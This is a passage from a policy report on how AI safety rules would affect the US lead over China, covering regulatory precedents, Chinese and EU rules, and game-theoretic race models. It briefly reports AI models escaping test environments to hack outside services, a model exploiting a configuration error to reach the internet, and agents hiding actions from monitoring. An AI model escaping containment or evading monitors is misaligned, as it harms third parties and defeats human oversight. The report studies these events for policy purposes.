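The closest case of a country restricting itself while others went ahead is American research on human embryonic stem cells. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private money to study other lines, and South Korea, Singapore and Israel openly supported the field. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) traced papers that cited 16 founding papers on these cells and compared American and foreign output before and after the policy. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, a discovery in cell biology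 from the same period. The policy didn't affect that field, so a general decline in American science relative to other countries would have appeared in both.

In 2002 and 2003, American work building on the founding papers was 59 percent lower, relative to foreign work, than expected from the comparison. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29 percent lower, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept the work physically separate from federally funded research. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

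This suggests that a country can recover, but the recovery took several years, and the American lead in AI is less than a year. An AI developer also couldn't recover as Harvard's stem-cell research did, by turning to private money, because private money already pays for frontier models and a binding rule would apply to it. But a testing rule takes away no funding, and there is no reason to expect a 30-day review to cause a 59 percent fall.

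American output had already fallen by about half in 2001, although the policy came only in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers before the policy existed. If so, a long argument about whether to regulate can itself hold back research, and a clear rule may do less harm than the prospect of an unknown one. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. When they compared against other kinds of stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, only the decline of 2002 and 2003 remained. They trust that result less because scientists could switch between the two kinds of stem-cell work.

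*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines French rules that apply to companies with at least 50 employees. These companies must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies just below the threshold also respond less than others when demand for their exports rises, which suggests that they avoid growing. A growth model fitted to these data implies that, across the whole economy, the rules reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, about as much as a 2.6 percent tax on profits would, and lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

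The number of minor inventions fell, but the number of radical patents did not. A company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to do so with a major invention. OpenAI and Google are far above any threshold that a legislator would choose, so the French result has little bearing on them. It is more relevant to a smaller developer approaching 10^26 operations, which might keep its next model just under the limit or wait until it could afford a much larger one. The 5.7 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because it comes from a model of French firms and is based on patents, while AI developers keep many of their best methods secret.

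Some of the most dramatic numbers concern the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and that new apps per quarter then fell by 47 percent. Using a model of the market, it estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

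A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, which it had never done on such a scale. It was also improving its automatic checks for copied apps and those that broke its privacy rules. More than a month before the law took effect, Google's store lost over 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store, which European users also relied on, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, only slightly more than before. Janßen and colleagues had judged that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the sudden fall, but the reply says they overlooked the clean-up. They also had no comparison group, because the law applies to companies anywhere that handle Europeans' data.

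The third that disappeared is therefore a poor measure of what the law did. Better evidence comes from their survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These are developers' own reports, and the survey missed those who had gone out of business, but they show that the law ended some products. App developers are numerous and often poor, and many of them earned their money from the personal data that the law restricted. They are much more like the small firms Schruers has in mind than like the few companies that train frontier models.

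### When AI companies stopped

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models. This is closer to the effect of a strict development rule than anything that happened to French firms or German apps. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the level of hacking skill that the company's safety policy calls critical.

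OpenAI stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its isolation and monitoring. It then went on with smaller training runs and evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the large run to 28 August.

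OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, and some reached the internet through flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The company therefore got some benefit from the pause. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately found a way for agents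 to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

The two stops lasted about 25 days in total, which is a fifth of a four-month lead. They probably set OpenAI back by less, because the August stop covered only part of its training. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra to selected customers by early September, so it doesn't seem to have fallen behind. Chinese developers didn't visibly catch up either. The gap in hacking skills between open and closed models was no shorter in Epoch AI's October figures than in AISI's June figures, though the two used different tests.

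Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public did not restrict training. The company doesn't appear to have lost its position as a result, since AISI still singled out the preview version of Mythos as one of two models that had made a jump in hacking. But Anthropic has become less willing to promise that it will stop training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February the company withdrew a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

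A company that pauses alone can lose customers and staff to domestic and foreign competitors. A national rule removes much of that risk because it applies to every domestic developer, but for the same reason it sets the country back more. While OpenAI paused, Anthropic and Google could carry on, so the American lead didn't depend on OpenAI's schedule. The summer's events are good evidence that one large developer can stop for two weeks and recover, but weak evidence about what would happen if all of them stopped, and no evidence about a pause of a year.

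### The cost of having no rule

OpenAI stopped because its safeguards had failed. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A rule requiring better safeguards earlier would have taken some time to meet, but it might have saved some of those 25 days. A fair estimate of how much a rule slows development has to subtract any delay the rule prevents.

Public distrust could reduce the United States' supply of compute, where its lead is largest. At the panel that Keith reported on, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that voters increasingly connect AI with surveillance and data centres, and he took protests against new data centres as a sign that people want more oversight. Fiefia said that support for compulsory audits appeared strong in Utah. If protesters block enough data centres, American developers will have less compute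 whatever the law says about testing. But neither speaker offered evidence that a safety law would reduce the protests, and people may object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without caring what models it runs.

The case about theft is stronger. Theft of the best American model's weights would wipe out the lead in released models until American developers finished a better one. Astral Codex Ten notes that measures to keep an AI system from hacking its way out of a data centre also help keep spies from hacking in. California's safety law already makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights. But a description alone doesn't stop a determined intelligence service, and Alexander's 1 percent doesn't include the cost of defences that would.

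Alexander also expects governments to overreact after a catastrophe, as he thinks they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A mild rule now could be worth having just to make that less likely. Suppose a serious accident would lead the government to stop frontier training for 180 days. A rule that adds 1 percent to training costs shortens the lead by 2.3 days, so it would save as much time as it loses if it lowered the chance of such an accident by 1.3 percentage points. If it halved the chance, as in Alexander's example, the initial chance would only have to be about 2.5 percent. A 30-day hold on all training would have to lower the chance by 17 points, and by another 17 each time a new model triggered the hold. No one knows these probabilities, and this rough calculation leaves out the harm from the accident itself, which would count in favour of both rules.

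## How China and the European Union regulated from behind

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to get their models through a government examination before offering a chatbot to the public. The best Chinese models were well behind the American ones when the examinations began, and Chinese developers have since closed much of the gap. The European Union also regulated while its companies were behind. It wrote a single comprehensive law, postponed some of the law's duties in 2026 before they applied, and still has no developer level with the American or Chinese leaders.

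### The Chinese examination

China began writing binding AI rules in 2021, starting with the algorithms that choose what people see on apps such as Douyin and Weibo. An algorithm that tailors the news to each user can push the official headlines out of view. A regulation of March 2022 required companies to be open about how their algorithms work and to let users control personalisation. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that platforms added a switch to turn recommendations off, but that other duties, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. In January 2023 a second regulation required labels on AI-generated media and real-name registration for deepfake services. The two regulations also gave the internet regulator a compulsory register of algorithms and some experience of dealing with AI companies, both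 of which it used after ChatGPT appeared.

China's first draft rules on generative AI, in April 2023, would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars published proposals for softening the draft, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied in private. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

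China's regulation was still demanding. A developer has to register its model, screen the training data and test the model with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. According to Sheehan, the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". A technical standard of February 2024 also bars developers from training on any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Under the same standard, the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

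At first the examination delayed some companies for months and drove others into industrial uses of AI. Approvals then became more frequent. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services filed with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The rule was in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose by about 40 percent, from about 14 to about 20. These figures don't show how long a typical company waited, and some of the rise may reflect a larger number of applicants.

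In January 2025, 17 months after the rule took effect, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the best American models then available.

### Sheehan's explanation, and how far it holds

Sheehan argues that capital, talent and compute mattered much more than regulation in helping China catch up, and doesn't claim that regulation helped. He adds that Beijing regulated in a way that kept the burden down. Officials call the method "small, fast, flexible". They issued narrow rules on particular problems instead of one large law, reused whatever had worked in the previous rule and left details to technical standards that companies helped to write. In 2022 regulators had only a crude understanding of the algorithms they were asking about, but by 2026, after years of meetings and test results, enforcement had become quicker and more reasonable.

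Good evidence supports the part about talent. Chan told Congress that up to half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. The American recovery since 2025 also fits. Sheehan attributes it to greater capital and compute, and no rule change in either country obviously explains it instead.

The effect of the rules is hard to measure because no one has observed China without them. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models between 2023 and 2025 was seven months, based on release dates. If the examination typically delayed a release by two months, the lag without it would have been five months, but the published figures can't separate out that delay. Chinese developers had perhaps a tenth of American compute, so they probably wouldn't have drawn level even without an examination. The rule therefore most likely delayed them by less than the full seven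 months, though the delay could still have been long enough to matter to a government with a lead of six to ten months.

The rule also left most of the development process alone. Data screening affects training, but the regulation exempts anyone who develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company waiting for permission to launch could go on training. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the New York Times article *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, points out that the Chinese rules also cover different subject matter from California's. California's law makes developers plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills large numbers of people, while the Chinese rules concentrate on information and data protection. It is much harder for engineers to prepare a model for a test of abilities no one has seen before than for a test of forbidden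 political answers.

China also limits how much business its companies lose while they wait for approval. Censorship and regulation keep the main Western competitors out of its market, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so a waiting company wasn't losing Chinese customers to OpenAI. Its domestic competitors had to pass the same examination. An American developer would get comparable protection at home only if the American rule also covered Chinese models, most of which are free to download.

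Sheehan's contrast between policy and fundamentals is also too sharp, because Chinese policy supplied some of the fundamentals. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that government support played a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models, though not the only one. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national fund meant to draw venture capital into robotics and other priorities. The Chinese state therefore made developers wait but also helped pay for their work. This doesn't refute Sheehan's main claim that a country can require extensive testing and still progress quickly, but China's experience is weaker evidence of what would happen in a country that copied only the testing.

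### Tighter when confident

Carnegie's history divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. In each period, the leadership chose between control and growth based on how strong it thought China was.

| Period | How leaders saw China's position in AI | The economy | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Invested heavily and regulated very little |
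| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in fields such as facial recognition | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Wrote the first binding rules and punished large technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softened the 2023 rule and put off a general AI law |
| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Required labels on AI content and watched DeepSeek closely |

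The third period is the most useful for a government deciding under pressure. Chinese leaders had just learned that they were behind, new American limits on chip sales looked as though they might cripple the industry, and protests had broken out over pandemic lockdowns. They kept the examination but made it possible to pass. The state planning commission, whose main job is economic growth, signed the 2023 regulation second of seven agencies, after the internet regulator. The government also tried to have the economic effects of new rules assessed before they were issued.

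After DeepSeek's success, officials in its home province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. These measures protect a competitive lead, or at least a valuable asset, and have little to do with safety.

The theory is plausible, but the first three periods can't show which of its two causes mattered more, because confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of the economy rose and fell together until 2025. Events since then suggest that confidence matters more. Leaders had shelved a national AI law when they felt weak. On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the planning commission praised the trillion-parameter models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released, and at the same briefing he promised to speed up work on the law, according to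 IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

Another explanation is that AI itself became more dangerous. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September 2026 a senior official at the internet regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's models had done that in July. A government might tighten its rules after such an event no matter how confident it felt.

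### Chinese rules by late 2026

The newer rules go beyond censorship. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from the previous December would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours and bring in a human when a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that the two companies would disable such agents in response. As with the European privacy law, some companies withdrew a product instead of adapting it.

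China's May 2026 policy on agents comes closer to the risks people worry about with frontier models. It names "operational loss of control" as a danger, asks developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and says users should keep the final decision. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes compulsory standards, government filing and product recalls for agents in sensitive fields such as healthcare, with self-regulation elsewhere. It also reports a target of 70 percent adoption across major industries by 2027, so the policy both restrains and promotes agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the text guidelines, not rules. A compulsory national standard on agent safety would settle whether the requirements are binding, and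 officials had begun drafting one by September.

In October the commerce and science ministries proposed China's first measure to single out frontier models by size. It would require a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute threshold, while four Chinese models exceed the parameter threshold. Technology already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule is final. The draft restricts exports but doesn't limit what anyone may train. Companies must already register these exports, though the law firm Akin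 says in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the scope of this duty is still unsettled.

Other measures from the same months reduce the burden on developers. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI companies are normally liable only when at fault, and Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) advises that documented safeguards will strengthen a company's defence. Under a November draft from the national data agency, reasonable precautions could reduce or remove a company's liability for harmful output, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

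The planning commission's plan for a general law has the same mixture. On 3 November one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, said that the law would cover models from development through to use and that companies should disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that Wang also promised transition periods, regular reviews to remove outdated clauses, and trial zones for each industry where companies could make mistakes. China still had no national AI law at the start of December. If the new law regulates development, Chinese developers would be working under limits on how they build models, which could supply the evidence that the 2023 regulation can't.

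### The European Union

The EU wrote one law for the whole field. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built their models, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models itself, order developers to withdraw them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,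 whichever is higher.

The threshold is a tenth of the American bill's, but it can still miss capable models. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5 above it and the almost equally capable Kimi K2.5 below it. The Act lets the Commission add models that fall below the threshold, but someone has to identify them first.

These duties apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Since Europe has few frontier developers, American and Chinese companies do most of the work of complying. That makes the political decision easier than it is in Washington, where a similar rule would mainly burden American companies. But foreign developers might respond by releasing their models late in Europe or not at all.

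The second group of duties concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or assessing students. In this report's terms, these are mostly rules on use. They were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

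Supporters of the delay argued that it would help European companies compete. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling far behind in AI and that overlapping digital rules were holding back its companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their strongest argument was practical. The technical standards for compliance were late, so a hospital supplier or a bank would have had to meet the duties without knowing what would satisfy an inspector.

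Civil liberties groups called the wider package a rollback of people's rights. People rejected by software for a job or a loan must wait 16 months longer for protections the EU had already promised them, and companies that prepared on time get no benefit from having done so. The timing also weakens the competitiveness argument, because the high-risk duties had never applied, so complying with them can't have caused Europe's lag. Fear of them might have contributed, just as American stem-cell research seems to have declined before the 2001 funding limits existed, but Draghi's own report also attributed the lag to scarce venture capital, expensive energy and a divided internal market. Postponing rules on hiring software may help European companies adopt AI sooner, but it does very little to help them train better frontier models.

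The Chinese and European cases support a limited version of Sheehan's view. China gained ground with the heavier rules in force, while Europe fell behind before most of its rules applied. Differences in capital and compute can explain this more easily than differences in regulation. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much a particular rule sets a country back.

### What a country in front can use

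China's way of revising rules is worth copying. Beijing replaced an unworkable draft within three months. The EU needed an amending law to change the date its high-risk duties applied, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives that law's start date as 27 July, six days before the duties were due. Companies had to prepare for a deadline that might change. Some of China's speed comes from having no independent parliament to persuade, which no democracy should want to imitate. But an American law could set out the duty to test and leave the details to an agency that updates them every few months, as long as the agency has the staff to do the work. Otherwise the law could end up depending on unfinished details, as the EU's did when its standards were late.

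Delay does less harm to a country that is behind. While a Chinese company waited for approval in 2023, it could learn from the papers and models that American developers kept releasing. The leading country has no one ahead of it to learn from. If its rule delays training as well as release, the newest methods arrive later for everyone, and the follower uses the time to catch up on the old ones.

Examiners in the country that is behind also have an easier job. By the time a Chinese model reaches them, American models of similar ability have usually been in use for six months or more, and people have seen what such models can do. Examiners in the leading country have to look for abilities that may be appearing for the first time. This will probably take longer than going through a set list of questions, and they may still miss something.

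The leading country's rules also have to cover models that no customer has used. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and Anthropic had built Mythos before the public knew about it. An examination required only when a company wants to offer a model to the public would have come too late to prevent the attack, and might not have applied to Mythos while Anthropic withheld it. A country several months behind can leave models largely unregulated before release at less risk, because the first dangerous model of each kind is likely to appear elsewhere. The leading country needs rules on testing and security inside the developer, and neither China's examinations nor Europe's first year of unenforced duties provides much evidence of how heavy a burden those rules would be.

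## Predicting how the rival will respond

The disadvantages of such rules also depend on how China responds once they are in force. Chinese developers might carry on as before or hurry to exploit the delay. They might also slow down, because they have less to copy or feel less pressure. Game theorists have built models of such races, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. These models help identify which facts about China matter, though none can predict what its government will do.

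### A race won by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. The other teams' precautions don't affect that probability, because only the winner's AI gets built.

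A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

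s = μ / (en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows every capability, the result depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would get about s − Δ by doing this and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e.

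The table gives the chance of disaster, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, less enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, and neither does a higher μ, the weight of skill relative to cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one. Knowledge of capabilities is harmful because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners that an uninformed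 team doesn't have.

The formula Δ/e also expresses a common argument for staying ahead, that a longer lead leaves more room for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes a government willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The argument also assumes that China would not attack first.

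The same formulas also cover the case where only the leader's government imposes a strict rule. Take two teams with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Now suppose the leader's government requires full safety. The follower can win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it prefers that to losing. The rule therefore lowers the chance of disaster to 30 percent, but it also lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.35 and raises the follower's from 0.3 to 0.7. This result depends on the follower cutting no more corners than it needs to, which requires it to know exactly how fast the leader is moving.

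### Luck, secrecy and desperate followers

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore made the outcome a matter of probability. If two states have scores of k₁ and k₂ after paying for safety, the first wins with probability

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

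The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1 and 73 percent if m is 10. When m is low, a state gains very little by cutting corners on safety, so the race is usually safer.

Whether openness makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners to win. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. The AI race doesn't look very decisive yet, because a lead of six to ten months in released models hasn't given the United States a permanent advantage. If that is right, official estimates of the gap probably make the race safer. They could make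 it more dangerous if recursive self-improvement let either country turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one, because news that the two were level would then give both a strong reason to hurry.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile gap of the late 1950s as one example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, perhaps hoping that Washington would give up, but the Americans believed they were behind and had built over 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible Soviet account of how few missiles it had might have prevented this. Fear of a German bomb similarly drove the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to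 fit.

They also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This applies to AI, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, when no one had won a race. Another finding is that a state takes more risks when its rival is less worried about disasters, so Washington needs to know how seriously Chinese leaders take the risk of losing control of AI.

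*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that making a technology safer can sometimes make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker and safer one. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may wait, and above 20 percent the leader may too. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the danger again, because both states would already be deploying the most powerful version they could build.

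Governments should be careful about which safety research they share with a rival. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research because it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first will know how to control it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, sharing is most likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already deploying dangerous versions. A small safety improvement can backfire when the rivals are less hostile and danger is the main thing keeping them from deploying. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided partly for fear of terrible mistakes. Their argument is about partial improvements, so it doesn't apply to a test that stops an unsafe model from being deployed at all.

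The other main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the size of the gap affects followers differently. It concludes that a follower with moderate enmity or little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but that a capable follower with high enmity takes that risk while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. A country that is six to ten months behind in AI seems to be a capable follower. Whether its enmity is also high depends on how much its leaders think they would lose by coming second.

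In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also took account of what their opponent had done in the previous round. A simulation using a small set of conditional strategies reproduced these patterns. The participants were not governments, and no real disaster was at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to falling behind than of how the Chinese leadership would respond.

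A follower can also respond with sabotage or a deal. Clancy and Naugle's model includes sabotage of the rival's data centres and power supply, and *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers pacts in which the follower gives up one technology in return for the leader's knowledge of others.

### A worked example

Suppose that two equally capable countries each choose between haste and caution. Winning is worth 1 to a country, its rival's win is worth v, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. So v measures how acceptable losing is to a country, and it equals 1 − e in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A hasty winner causes a disaster 20 percent of the time and a cautious winner 5 percent of the time. If both countries are hasty, each wins half the time. A cautious country facing a hasty one wins with probability p. These values are invented for illustration.

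If the rival is hasty, the expected payoffs are:

haste: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.4 + 0.4v

caution: 0.95p + 0.8(1 − p)v

The second line adds the value of a cautious win to the value of a hasty win by the rival, each multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. Caution is better if

0.95p + 0.8v − 0.8pv > 0.4 + 0.4v

p(0.95 − 0.8v) > 0.4(1 − v)

p > 0.4(1 − v) / (0.95 − 0.8v)

If the rival is cautious, a cautious country gets 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5v) and a hasty one gets 0.8(1 − p) + 0.95pv. The table shows how high p must be for caution to be the better choice against each kind of rival.

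| Value of a rival's win (v) | Rival is hasty | Rival is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 42% | Above 41% |
| 0.5 | Above 36% | Above 27% |
| 0.9 | Above 17% | Caution always pays |

Even a country that considers losing as bad as a disaster should accept a small reduction in its chance of winning, from 50 percent to 42, to avoid the extra danger of rushing. A country that would be comfortable with losing should accept a very large reduction.

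The rival's choice changes what a country should do only when p is between the values in the two columns. If v is 0.5 and p is 30 percent, for example, each country prefers to match its rival, whether the rival is cautious or hasty. A unilateral rule is then a mistake if the rival ignores it, but mutual caution would suit both countries. If p rises to 40 percent, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

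The United States is ahead, so it has more to lose and more room to be cautious. Suppose it would win 80 percent of the time if both countries were hasty. If v is 0.5, the United States would do better to be cautious against a hasty China as long as the American chance of winning stayed above 58 percent. With a lead of six to ten months, a 30-day review seems unlikely to lower that chance by 22 points, but a year-long pause might.

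The result also depends on how dangerous haste is. If a hasty winner causes a disaster only 10 percent of the time, the thresholds for two equal countries facing a hasty rival rise to 47, 45 and 32 percent. If haste is no more dangerous than caution, any loss of ground is a mistake. People who disagree about regulation may therefore disagree only about China, or only about the danger of AI.

### What China's leaders and companies want

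How much the United States would lose if China won the AI race depends partly on what China wants from AI. If China is trying to build superintelligence and use it to dominate other countries, the United States has reason to treat a Chinese victory as a near-total loss. If China mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and offices, the United States could come second in some areas and still prosper. China's aims also affect how it behaves, since a government chiefly interested in adoption loses less by reaching the frontier late.

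Rendall and colleagues argue that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see little of the secrecy and few of the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. China's adoption target for AI agents supports their view, as does Chinese companies' habit of publishing their model weights, which would make little sense if the goal were a decisive secret advantage.

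Rendall and colleagues cite the absence of secrecy controls as evidence against a race. That evidence has become less reassuring since some DeepSeek employees reportedly gave up their passports and Beijing drafted limits on exporting model technology, although a government might protect any valuable industry in this way.

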